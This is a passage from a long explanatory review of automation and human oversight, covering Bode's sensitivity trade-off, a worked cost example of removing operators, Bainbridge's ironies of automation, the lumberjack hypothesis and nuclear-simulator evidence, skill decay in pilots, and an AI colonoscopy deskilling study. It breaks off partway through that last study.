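The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. The total is zero, so reducing disturbances at some frequencies means amplifying them at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the surface down in one place makes it rise elsewhere. If the process is unstable without control, like a rocket balancing on its exhaust, the total is positive, so the designer must accept more amplification than reduction.

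Making a feedback controller stronger reduces slow disturbances further but can amplify some faster ones more. Suppose a process responds with two lags of one second each, and let k be the strength of the correction. The open loop is L = k / (s + 1)², where s is the frequency variable, and feedback multiplies each disturbance by S = 1 / (1 + L). With k = 8, feedback cuts very slow disturbances to a ninth of their size but makes those that repeat about every two seconds roughly 1.7 times as large. With k = 99, it cuts the slow ones to a hundredth but makes those that repeat about every 0.6 seconds five times as large. The stronger controller is much better if nearly all real disturbances are slow, and it will look better in every test that contains only slow ones.

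Designers work within this limit by placing the amplification at frequencies where they expect little disturbance. Under the theorem, they could spread it thinly over a very wide range of frequencies, but real sensors and motors work only up to a certain speed, which limits the usable range. So, as with the firebreak, good performance depends on knowing what kind of disturbance will come.

Bode's result is a theorem about linear feedback loops, and applying it to organisations is an analogy. A hospital has no sensitivity function, and its staff can change the rules during an emergency, whereas the controller in the theorem follows the same rule throughout. Even engineers can partly avoid the limit if they can measure a disturbance before it reaches the process. The theorem proves that one class of machines faces a trade-off, but it does not show that hospitals or airlines have a fixed total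 of robustness to share out.

Doyle's group has extended such arguments beyond machines by applying control theory to glycolysis, the process by which cells break down sugar for energy. *Quantum-Like Interdependence Theory Advances Autonomous Human–Machine Teams (A-HMTs)* reports their finding that the feedback in glycolysis and its need for some of its own product to run force a trade-off between robustness and efficiency. The same paper says that human teams cannot be controlled in Doyle's technical sense. Woods also accepts that the ideas of control engineering have to be "reframed substantially" before they apply to people.

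### A worked example

Whether the trade-off matters in a particular case depends on how often surprises occur and how much they cost. The following figures are invented. A company runs a million operations a year, which could be flights, deliveries or medical procedures. With operators, it has five ordinary accidents, each costing one unit. It also meets s surprises. Operators recover from 90% of them, and each of the remaining 10% costs 10 units. The total cost is

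5 + (0.1 × 10 × s) = 5 + s

Without operators, the machine has only one ordinary accident, because it does not get tired or distracted. But it fails to recover from 40% of surprises, so the total is

1 + (0.4 × 10 × s) = 1 + 4s

The company is better off without operators only if s is below 4/3, or about 1.33 surprises per million operations. Above that, the losses from surprises outweigh the savings on ordinary accidents.

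| Surprises per million operations | Cost with operators | Cost without operators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.33 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| 5 | 10 | 21 |
| 20 | 25 | 81 |

Removing operators can reduce the number of accidents while raising their total cost. At five surprises per million operations, the company would average 5.5 accidents with operators and three without them, but the total cost without operators would be more than twice as high. Removing operators reduces the number of accidents as long as s is below about 13.3, which is ten times the break-even point for total cost. Anyone who judges the change by the accident count will therefore approve it over a wide range of s in which it raises the total cost.

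If s is 20 and the company tries the machine without operators for 50,000 operations, it should expect one surprise on average. If surprises occur independently, the chance of meeting none is e⁻¹, or about 37%. The machine has a 60% chance of recovering from each surprise, so the chance of no unrecovered surprise is about 67%. The chance of a trial with no accident of any kind is about 64% without operators and 70% with them. A clean trial is therefore almost no evidence of which arrangement is safer, although one costs more than three times as much as the other. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one unrecovered surprise, the company would need to run about 375,000 operations.

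The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the machine failed to recover from only 20% of surprises, the break-even point would rise from 1.33 to 4 per million. If it recovered as often as the operators did, or if surprises did little damage, removing the operators would be worthwhile at any value of s. The example also leaves out wages, which would favour the machine, and assumes that operators stay equally skilled however rarely they use their skills. It shows only that a large cost can exist for a long time without appearing in the results, and that s and the two recovery rates are the numbers worth finding out.

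### Why organisations do not see the cost

The cost is harder to see in real systems than in the example. Nobody knows s, and Woods and Cook (1998) observe in *Characteristics of Patient Safety* that people stop many failures before they become accidents. Woods also describes a "fluency law", which says that people who handle difficulties well make the work look easy. A manager watching from a distance sees a smooth operation and concludes that it contains few difficulties.

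Woods rejects three arguments that organisations use to explain the risk away: that surprises are rare, that their record of improvement has already reduced the danger, and that poor responses happen because people do not follow the rules.

His rejection of the first is too sweeping. In the worked example, the company would be right to remove its operators if it knew that surprises occurred less than once per million operations. But it is unlikely to know this, because records that leave out recoveries make surprises look rarer than they are.

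A record of improvement can hide a loss of resilience. A fall in ordinary accidents from five to one is good news, but the share of surprises that end without recovery could rise from 10% to 40% over the same period. Preventing ordinary accidents and recovering from surprises are different abilities, and evidence about the first arrives much sooner. Rules are also a poor guide to situations that their writers did not foresee.

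Budgets add to the problem because the saving from removing an operator is certain and appears in this year's accounts, while the resulting harm is uncertain, may come in a later year, and may fall on passengers, patients or another company. A manager can therefore make a reasonable decision based on the budget figures and still leave the organisation worse off.

### What researchers have measured

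Parts of the theory can be measured, and the results support a trade-off in some systems but don't show that it is the same everywhere. *An agent based model representation to assess resilience and efficiency* simulates simplified food supply chains. In certain kinds of network, traders who followed economic rationality moved a lot of food but built up fewer stocks than in other networks, and they had fewer alternative partners to turn to after a disruption. The outcome also depended on how traders dealt with one another and on the type of shock. The researchers add that trust between traders, which their model leaves out, might change it too.

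*Network structure impacts global commodity trade growth and resilience* applies a method from ecology to real trade flows. A network is more efficient when its flows follow a few definite routes, and more redundant when they have alternatives. A country that buys all its wheat from one supplier has an efficient arrangement, while one that buys equal amounts from three has a more redundant one. The paper argues that such networks can become more efficient and less redundant over the long term, depending on their circumstances and on what people decide. But the method defines efficiency and redundancy as two shares of a whole, so when one rises the other has to fall. The method is therefore useful for tracking the balance between them, but it cannot show on its own that efficiency makes a network worse at surviving shocks. To show that, researchers need to compare how different networks fare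 when shocks arrive.

Resilience has several parts that can conflict. *A General Multicriteria Optimization Perspective on Resilience* (2026) calculates how much one measure of resilience must worsen to improve another slightly. This amount varied from case to case, and the paper concludes that whether a trade-off is favourable depends on the individual case rather than the pair of measures. It did not compare resilience with efficiency, but its findings give reason to doubt that any general rate of trade-off exists between those two either.

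Reliability and resilience can also conflict. Paglioni and colleagues warn that highly reliable systems may be brittle when something unmodelled happens, and cite the space shuttle as a system designed for reliability that could not adapt to changing conditions. They add that measures to improve resilience can make a system less reliable. For instance, a manual override lets an operator rescue a system from a faulty computer, but it also lets someone switch off a computer that is working properly.

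The broader claims have weaker evidence. *Resilience* (2026) states that resilience "necessarily entails a trade-off" and that a resilient system cannot maximise any single feature, such as performance. This is plausible where resources are limited, but it is a general argument, and a measurement in one system cannot show that it holds for all systems.

Woods supports his account with NASA's history under its 1990s policy of "faster, better, cheaper." He points to three space exploration failures in 1999 and the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 as signs that systems grew more brittle under that pressure. But he chose these cases knowing how they ended, and the same policy also produced Mars Pathfinder, which landed successfully in 1997 at a low cost for a planetary mission. A fair test would compare all the missions under the policy with more expensive ones, both on failure rate and on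 how much science they delivered for the money. Even a higher failure rate might be acceptable for uncrewed probes if NASA could afford many more of them, but not for a crewed shuttle.

*Patients and staff perspectives on hospital ward strain*, a systematic review published in 2026, found that most of the studies it covered did not systematically adjust for how ill or complex the patients were. Without that adjustment, researchers cannot tell how much a lack of spare staff contributed when patients did worse on a busy ward, because the ward may have had sicker patients.

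Researchers could test Woods's claim that systems are more brittle than their stakeholders think before an accident happens. They could ask managers to predict how a system will cope with unfamiliar problems, run those problems in a simulator, and compare the results with the predictions. The claim is hard to prove wrong if it is used only to explain events afterwards, because researchers can attribute any collapse to brittleness and any survival to someone having adapted.

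### When automation improves both

The trade-off between efficiency and resilience applies only to a system that already uses its resources well. Many systems do not, and automation can then improve both. Suppose ten services each keep one spare server that only they can use. If software can move any spare to any service, the company might keep four in a common pool. It then has six fewer idle machines, and a service that loses three servers can replace all three instead of only one. The pool would be worse only if more than four services lost a server at the same time, for example because of a fault in the software that manages the pool.

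Some automation also helps in situations that its designers never considered. The protection against pitching up too far, which helped the captain who landed on the Hudson, limits what the aircraft does regardless of why it is low and slow, though it still depends on correct sensor readings. Automation that relies on a short list of expected causes is useful in fewer situations.

Good organisation can have a similar effect. *One Tension to Rule Them All*, an article in the newsletter Protocolized, disputes that efficiency and thoroughness are best understood as a trade-off. It describes an emergency protocol with only two steps: put frontline staff who know the situation in a position to decide, and give them unlimited access to senior leaders. According to the article, such protocols are remarkably effective for their simplicity. If so, an organisation can get better at handling emergencies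 with little harm to its normal work, although senior leaders have to be free to answer.

Efficiency may even support resilience by freeing resources for it. *Quantum-Like Interdependence Theory* argues that a well-run, efficient hospital has more energy left for adapting. It bases this on a news report about why COVID-19 overwhelmed American hospitals. The report's headline attributed this to a long drive for efficiency, but the report also found that financially weaker hospitals, which tended to be public or rural, were more vulnerable. That finding doesn't establish the paper's claim, since a hospital can be financially strong because it serves wealthier patients. Still, a company that saves money through automation can become more resilient by spending some of it on spare equipment, training or people. The law of stretched systems describes the pressure to spend it on more output instead.

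Letting the machine do the routine work and keeping the operators for surprises may not secure both benefits, because of the out-of-the-loop problem: experiments suggest that more automation tends to improve routine performance and worsen performance when the automation fails. In the worked example, this arrangement would combine the machine's single ordinary accident with the operators' 90% recovery rate, for a total of 1 + s, which is lower than either alternative at any number of surprises above zero. But that calculation assumes the operators would still recover from 90% of surprises after they stopped doing the routine work.

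## What does monitoring do to an operator's ability to take over?

The case for letting a machine do the routine work and keeping operators for surprises was based on the assumption that they would still recover from 90% of surprises after becoming monitors. Let r be the share they actually recover from, and s the number of surprises per million operations, as before. The total cost is 1 + 10(1 − r)s. If r falls to 70%, the cost is 1 + 3s. This is still lower than the 1 + 4s of the machine alone, but it is lower than the manual arrangement's 5 + s only when there are fewer than two surprises per million operations. A company that plans to keep its operators as monitors therefore needs to know how far r will fall.

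### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why monitoring might reduce an operator's ability to take over. The paper is mainly about process plants, but it also discusses cockpits. She used "irony" to mean a result that is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

She begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer cannot work out how to automate everything, so the operators keep whatever is left. A plant may run and shut down automatically, for example, but still need people to start it up and handle abnormal conditions. Nobody chose these tasks to suit people or to fit together, and the designer may have given little thought to helping people do them.

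The operators must also watch the automation and, if it goes wrong, take over or call a more experienced supervisor. But a supervisor who has not practised will struggle as well.

Taking over requires skill at the controls. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argues that someone who has only been monitoring may control the process like a beginner, and that these swings make the original fault harder to diagnose. If the temperature is swinging, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was too strong.

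Skills fade over months and years, but a single day of monitoring can also leave operators unprepared to take over. People who control a process by hand keep an up-to-date mental picture of it, which according to Bainbridge consists of predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. If the temperature in a reactor is rising, an operator who opened the cooling valve five minutes ago may expect the temperature to peak soon, while someone who has been watching the automation sees only that it is rising.

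Operators need time to understand the current state of a process. Bainbridge reports that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time and must act on very little information. The emergency also calls for unusual actions, which require more skill than normal and less other work, but the operator has lost skill through monitoring and has extra work because of the fault.

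The hardest problem she raises is how an operator can check the machine's decisions. A company installs a computer because it can decide faster than a person and take more factors into account, which also means that no person can follow its reasoning as it happens. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should be good enough to overrule it.

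The computer could work more slowly, using methods a person can follow, but this gives up some of its advantage. Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke apply a similar argument to people who take advice from AI systems. They argue that these systems often replace the human analysis they were meant to support, and that the person may then become a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less.

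Bainbridge thought some processes do not need an operator who is ready to take over. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine can do it. If a fault develops within seconds and without warning, even someone controlling the process by hand would have no useful picture of its state. She wanted a reliable automatic response to such faults, and thought that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Monitoring therefore does the most harm when people have time to act but not enough to rebuild their picture of the process, and cannot simply stop it, as in an aircraft.

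She based her paper mainly on reasoning and on what she knew of industrial practice. She did not measure how much monitoring impairs an operator's ability to take over, but later experimenters tried to.

### Attention to a machine that rarely fails

An operator has to notice a fault before taking over. Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare. She concluded that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for no more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. In her view, people therefore cannot monitor for unlikely faults, so an alarm has to do it, but someone then has to notice if the alarm fails.

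The usual ways of keeping people alert have weaknesses. Managers can require operators to write down readings at regular intervals, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Designers can show the correct values beside the actual ones, but operators will not look at the display if the computer rarely fails. Making the computer fail more often would keep operators watching, but they would stop trusting it.

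The half-hour limit applies to a person watching something that almost never changes. Most pilots and plant operators have other work, which keeps them awake but draws their attention away from the automation. Researchers call the result complacency, which NASA slides define as failing to monitor an otherwise reliable system. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh linked it in 1993 to automation that works properly for a long time before it first fails.

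Complacency can be a case of Hollnagel's trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness, although the word suggests laziness. An operator who checks a gauge once a minute makes more than 100,000 checks in a year of 220 eight-hour shifts. If the automation fails once a year, the operator finds nothing wrong on nearly every check, while their other tasks produce results every day.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pump slowly loses power, a controller may open a valve further to keep the flow constant. The operator sees a normal flow until the valve is fully open, and then has to deal with a serious fault that has been growing for hours. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously because gradual decline, though it may be a strength in people, makes a machine's failures harder to spot.

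Bainbridge accepts that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the readings they use for control, but may be just as poor as monitors at noticing changes in other readings. Manual operators and monitors differ most in how well they notice faults that would have affected the operator's own control of the process.

Automation does not always leave people with spare attention. In *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, Casner and Hutchins (2019) draw on aviation experience to propose minimum training for drivers of partly automated cars. They found that working with automation sometimes made it harder for pilots to pay attention and manage distractions, many of which came from the automation.

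People monitor differently after they have experienced a failure. Merlo and colleagues (2000) found that people who had missed an aid's first failure became better at detecting later ones. Most experiments present several failures in one session, so their averages include people who already know that the machine can fail. An operator whose system fails once in ten years is like a participant facing the first failure.

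### Understanding the situation

A person may notice a fault and still not understand it. The NASA slides list three problems that can arise when someone takes over from automation: the person does not notice the fault, does not understand it, or has lost the skill to deal with it. The slides attribute the lack of understanding partly to the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember what they produced themselves better than what they only read or heard. Operators who choose each action have to work out the state of the system first, a step they can skip when they watch a machine choose.

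Researchers call this understanding "situation awareness". The engineer Mica Endsley's widely used definition is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Researchers can measure it by pausing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking questions. They might ask a pilot how high the aircraft is, whether it is where it should be and where it will be in a minute.

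In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris tested how students performed after an automated adviser failed. In general, the more of the decision the adviser had taken over, the less aware students were of the situation and the worse they did without it. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm than full automation. The students had only one task, so competing work cannot explain the result. This fits the view that people understand less when they stop making decisions themselves, though a single experiment with students does not show how large the effect would be among professionals.

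Situation awareness also appears to affect how quickly people take over. Sethumadhavan (2009) and Clark and colleagues (2017) both found that it correlated with the time people needed to resume manual control after a problem with the automation.

How much a delay matters depends on the system. The crew of Qantas flight 32 could circle near Singapore while they worked out what had happened. If a driver needs three seconds to take over a car at 120 km/h, the car travels about 100 metres in that time. The takeover time may also understate the problem, because a driver can grab the wheel within a second and still not know about the car in the next lane. Experimenters therefore need to measure what people do after they take over, and whether it was right.

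Driving studies have tested only a narrow set of failures. Kanaan and Donmez (2024) classified the failures used in 164 studies of automation in road vehicles. Only two studies used what they called systemic failures, in which the automation goes wrong because of a problem elsewhere in the system, such as a bad sensor reading. Many used similar scenarios in which the driver had to take over. The results may be sound for those scenarios but of little use for predicting how drivers handle a car that follows a false reading without signaling any uncertainty.

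Automation's effect on road deaths is disputed. De Winter and Eisma (2024) presented Tesla as a company that had ignored the research on automation's harmful effects without any sign of a significant rise in fatal accidents. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) objects that this ignores recalls by the US road safety regulator. Neither point shows how well drivers take over. A car could have fewer routine crashes but worse takeovers, leaving the total unchanged, and a recall shows a defect but not how many people it harmed.

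### The lumberjack hypothesis

If monitoring weakens people's understanding, the more a machine does, the worse they should cope when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack hypothesis, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues illustrate it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* with software that helps surgeons navigate inside a patient's body. Software that does more should make surgeons faster and more accurate when it works properly, but do more harm when it fails.

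According to the hypothesis, a higher degree of automation should improve routine performance and reduce workload, but it should also reduce situation awareness and worsen performance when the automation fails. Wickens's group tested these predictions in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

The experiments used very different tasks and rarely reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by score, giving two conditions the same rank if their scores did not differ significantly. It then used Kendall's τ to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of conditions in which the rankings agree minus the number in which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties. A value of +1 means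 that more automation always went with a higher score, −1 that it always went with a lower one, and 0 that there was no consistent relation.

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average τ | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

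All four averages are in the predicted direction. The benefit to routine performance is well supported, but the other three results are weaker. The workload result just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and the awareness result barely meets it. Of the nine experiments on performance after a failure, five found that it got worse with more automation, three found essentially no relation, and one showed the opposite trend.

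These values of τ measure consistency, not the size of the harm. If an experiment has only two conditions and the difference between them is significant, τ is +1 or −1, whether people took 5% longer to respond or five times as long. The meta-analysis therefore gives some support to the idea that r falls as automation increases, but it does not show whether r would fall from 90% to 85% or to 30%.

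The meta-analysis also looked for the point at which the harm begins, using six experiments in which the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action, as if a weather display went from showing pilots a storm to choosing their route round it. In these experiments, average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. People who have to keep choosing what to do may also have to keep understanding the situation, which agrees with the generation effect. But only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is promising but not yet a safe basis for design.

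The meta-analysis did not find the medium degree of automation that designers had hoped for, one that would give most of the benefit with few drawbacks. Each increase in automation seemed to bring some additional risk, although that risk might stay low if people remained involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

### Experts in a nuclear control room

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the other four, which used military personnel, air traffic controllers and airline pilots, and found little sign of the predicted pattern. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four, worsened it in another and had no effect in the other two. Only one of them measured performance after a failure, and it found no significant effect.

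This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because some of these experiments were very small. One had six participants and another had three per condition. The experiment that measured performance after a failure tested 20 air traffic controllers with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005). When the software worked, the controllers did better with it than by hand. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse with it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

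*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire nuclear power plant. Eight crews of three licensed operators worked through procedures using software that could automate different amounts of the work. Each crew worked at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual.

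In each scenario, the crew spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief valves. One valve stuck open, so the software could not go on to the next step, and the crew needed to close a second valve to block the leak. The crew had to deal with the faulty valve again after a disturbance elsewhere in the plant and then an automatic reactor shutdown.

If the hypothesis is right, crews with more automation should cope worse. In the experiment, more automation had no significant effect on how fast or how well crews responded, or on their workload. Situation awareness, as the researchers measured it, improved with more automation.

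Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their main objection was that a plant valve had failed, while the software that helped the crew was still working as designed. The hypothesis is about what happens when that software itself breaks down or gives bad advice. When it works, it might well help people manage faults better the more it does.

The two experimenters disagreed with this objection, since the crew lost the software's help at the stuck valve whatever the reason. Even one of the study's critics thought this failure was typical of real ones. The objection is still partly right, because a crew knows it has to act when its software stops at a visible obstacle, but may not realize this when the software gives a plausible but wrong instruction.

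Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of awareness. The operators rated how important various readings had been, and the experimenters compared their answers with those of experts. But an operator may know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The operators also gave their ratings after each scenario, when they might have understood a problem that had confused them earlier. The experimenters had chosen this method because pausing a realistic simulation to ask questions disrupts the work. So the experiment gives some evidence that automation did not stop operators from knowing what was important, but weaker evidence about what they knew when the valve stuck.

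The operators' own opinions suggest the opposite. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe what appears to be the same experiment, which they date to 2002. With more automation, the operators reported more difficulty with being out of the loop and poorer cooperation with the software, both statistically significant effects. Wickens and colleagues wanted to give these reports more weight. The reports could reflect a real loss of control that the crews made up for, or unfamiliarity with new software, or a dislike of it.

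With only eight crews, the experiment could also have missed a real effect on performance. In a simple comparison of two conditions across eight crews, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is large. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios. The larger analysis had a reported power of 0.94 and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This makes a large effect less likely, but a small one could still matter in an industry where a single failure can have severe consequences.

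The one unanswered objection is that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether automation improves normal work at the expense of emergencies.

Three other simulator studies in the same slides give a similarly mixed picture:

- In a smaller experiment from 2002, automated procedures improved routine performance and had no effect on performance after a failure. Most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone.
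- In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped it past failures. The researchers searched the results for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop and had experts examine 17 probable cases. They concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. The study had no comparison group with less automation.
- In data from 1998, the researchers tried to calculate the degree of automation in six realistic scenarios from what the plant's automatic devices had done. Different formulas gave such different answers that almost any ranking was possible.

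The 1998 result is a problem for both sides. A laboratory experiment can switch one function from manual to automatic while keeping everything else the same, but a power plant has interlocks, controllers and automatic sequences all working at once. The plant may therefore have no single degree of automation to relate to the crew's performance. Jamieson and Skraaning note that several airlines gave up rigid definitions of automation levels for the same reason.

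### What counts as an automation failure?

The argument over the stuck valve became a wider one about definitions. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have not agreed on which failures are suitable for testing predictions about people. Too narrow a definition leaves out many real accidents, while too broad a definition counts every bad outcome as an automation failure and makes the hypothesis almost impossible to refute.

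They proposed several categories of failure. Some are simple losses of a function, such as a computer losing power. Others are systemic, as when a faulty sensor feeds false data to a computer that is otherwise working. In others, the design misleads people, for instance by hiding a change of mode. The stuck valve stopped the software from doing its job, though it was not a software failure in the narrow sense.

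Fifteen commentaries followed, and they disagreed about what counts as an automation failure. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to include the whole system of people and machines around the automation. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discussed the limits of the idea as the system's boundaries expand, and defended using more than one definition. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that researchers should focus on how well the display shows people what the automation is doing, since accidents also happen when the automation performs as designed.

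Which evidence counts depends on how "failure" is defined. The definition in slides from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, includes any case in which automation does not perform as the person expects. Under that definition, the nuclear experiment is a fair test of the hypothesis, and the results count against the hypothesis. But the experiment hardly tests it under the narrower definition that Wickens and colleagues used in their reply. Researchers should therefore say before an experiment which failures the hypothesis covers, so that neither side can redefine the term after seeing the results.

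The commentators agreed more about the weaknesses of existing experiments. None defended the usual practice of making automation fail suddenly and without explanation. In many experiments the failures also come at random, so participants can learn how often the machine fails but not when to expect it. Real operators may learn that a system becomes unreliable in fog or when a particular sensor freezes, and watch it more closely then. Laboratory results could therefore overstate the problem. They could also understate it, because participants who see several failures in an hour have less chance to become complacent than someone who has seen none in ten years.

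Supporters of the hypothesis also point to accidents. Gawron (2019) listed 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, and by one count 58% of them involved people who were out of the loop or had lost awareness of the situation. This shows that the problem also affects experienced professionals, not just inexperienced students in laboratories. But like the "human error" figure, the list leaves out successful recoveries, so it cannot show whether more automation makes a failed takeover more likely.

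The laboratory evidence gives designers of simple systems good reason to expect worse takeovers as automation increases, and Jamieson and Skraaning accept this. Their experiments give reason to doubt that the effect is always large for trained crews doing complex work, but do not show that it is zero. Supporters of the hypothesis reply that it concerns probabilities, so a few experiments without the effect do not refute it. This is reasonable, but they then need to say when the effect should appear. They have suggested that it is stronger when operators have competing tasks and weaker when the display makes the automation's behaviour clear.

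A better experiment would use experienced crews and measure both their routine performance and their response to a single unexpected failure. Each crew could be surprised only once, so the researchers would need many more than eight crews, with a separate group for each degree of automation. They could also report how strongly the data favour no effect over an effect of a stated size, since a non-significant result may only mean that there were too few crews. Such an experiment would be expensive. It would give an estimate of r for operators who have been monitoring for hours, but not for those who have been monitoring for years.

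## How much skill do operators lose, and how fast?

Operators who have monitored a process for years may have lost skills as well as an up-to-date picture of the process. A pilot who rarely flies by hand may become clumsy at the controls or unable to work out the aircraft's position without a map display. Younger pilots may never have learned either skill well. Bainbridge expected this last problem to grow as operators who had once worked by hand retired.

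Each of these losses can lower r, the share of surprises that operators recover from. Suppose recovery has three steps: noticing the fault, working out what to do, and doing it. Using invented numbers, if operators succeed at these steps 97%, 97% and 96% of the time, r is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.96, or about 90%. If years of monitoring reduce the second figure to 75%, r falls to about 70%. Testing only how smoothly operators handle the controls would miss this decline, so researchers need to measure hand skills and thinking skills separately.

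### Forgetting after training

In a typical study of skill decay, people learn a task, take a test, go days or months without practice, and then take the test again. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 such results from 53 articles. It expressed the loss as d, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary between people. The loss was close to zero (d = −0.01) immediately after training and reached d = −1.4 after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after such a gap would do worse than 92% of people who had just finished training.

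People lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tests of accuracy than on tests of speed. They lost less on natural tasks than on artificial ones, which is mildly encouraging for operators because their tasks are natural.

*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis of 111 results, found a smaller average loss of −0.38. For gaps longer than a day, the averages ranged from −0.24 to −0.84, but the loss did not grow steadily with the length of the gap. It also found more decay in more cognitively demanding tasks, and in tasks made up of separate steps with a definite beginning and end.

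A likely reason that thinking skills fade faster than manual skills is that manual tasks provide more cues. A pilot who is steering sees the aircraft drift and sees the effect of each correction, which prompts the next one. An operator shutting down a plant from memory may have nothing to prompt the next step and no sign of having missed one. People also repeat common movements thousands of times, but may practise a rare diagnosis only twice. The meta-analyses provide better evidence for the difference in how fast these skills fade than for either explanation.

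Earlier reviews of skill loss are less useful for predicting how much a particular operator will lose. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which gathered 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement, points out that those reviews used a modest number of studies, most with short gaps in practice. The reviews also grouped these gaps into broad ranges instead of using their exact lengths, so nobody can use them to calculate a reliable loss per month.

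An airline captain may have practised for decades before the automation arrived, and still watches the aircraft fly every working day. Both should make the captain lose skill more slowly than someone who has just finished a training course. But a captain may also go ten years without using some skills, and very few experiments last that long.

### Airline pilots

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with three levels of automation: with the autopilot flying, by hand with the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), and by hand using only the basic instruments. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers recorded the percentage of tasks on which pilots made at least one operationally significant error, such as straying too far from the intended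 speed, altitude or course.

The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning held up well, even among those who said they rarely practised. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had more difficulty with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot has to build and keep updating a picture of where the aircraft is, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

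His team suggested that pilots may keep these thinking skills if they stay engaged while the automation flies. For instance, a pilot who works out each turn before the computer makes it is practicing navigation.

The result agrees with the research on forgetting and with Prophet (1976), which reported that pilots returning after a break kept well-learned control skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures within months. However, Casner's team tested each pilot at only one stage of a career and had no scores from before the pilots began to rely on automation. Some may never have been good at navigating without a map, so nobody can say how much skill the pilots had lost.

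Other researchers found that hand flying was more sensitive to practice. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots who had flown more in the recent past handled the aircraft better. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) reported that long-haul pilots, who make few landings, generally flew a manual approach less precisely than short-haul pilots, who make many.

These findings are compatible with Casner's, because a pilot can fly less precisely without making an operationally significant error. That loss of precision would be harmless on an ordinary approach but might matter in a strong crosswind or with damaged controls. However, Haslbeck and Hoermann compared different people, and long-haul pilots differ from short-haul pilots in more than how often they land. Researchers would need to follow the same pilots as they moved between fleets to separate the effect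 of lack of practice from those other differences.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Medicine provides a before-and-after comparison. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer. AI systems can now analyse the video during the examination and draw a box round anything that looks like a growth.

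*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The clinics were taking part in a trial in which the date determined whether the AI was on or off, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

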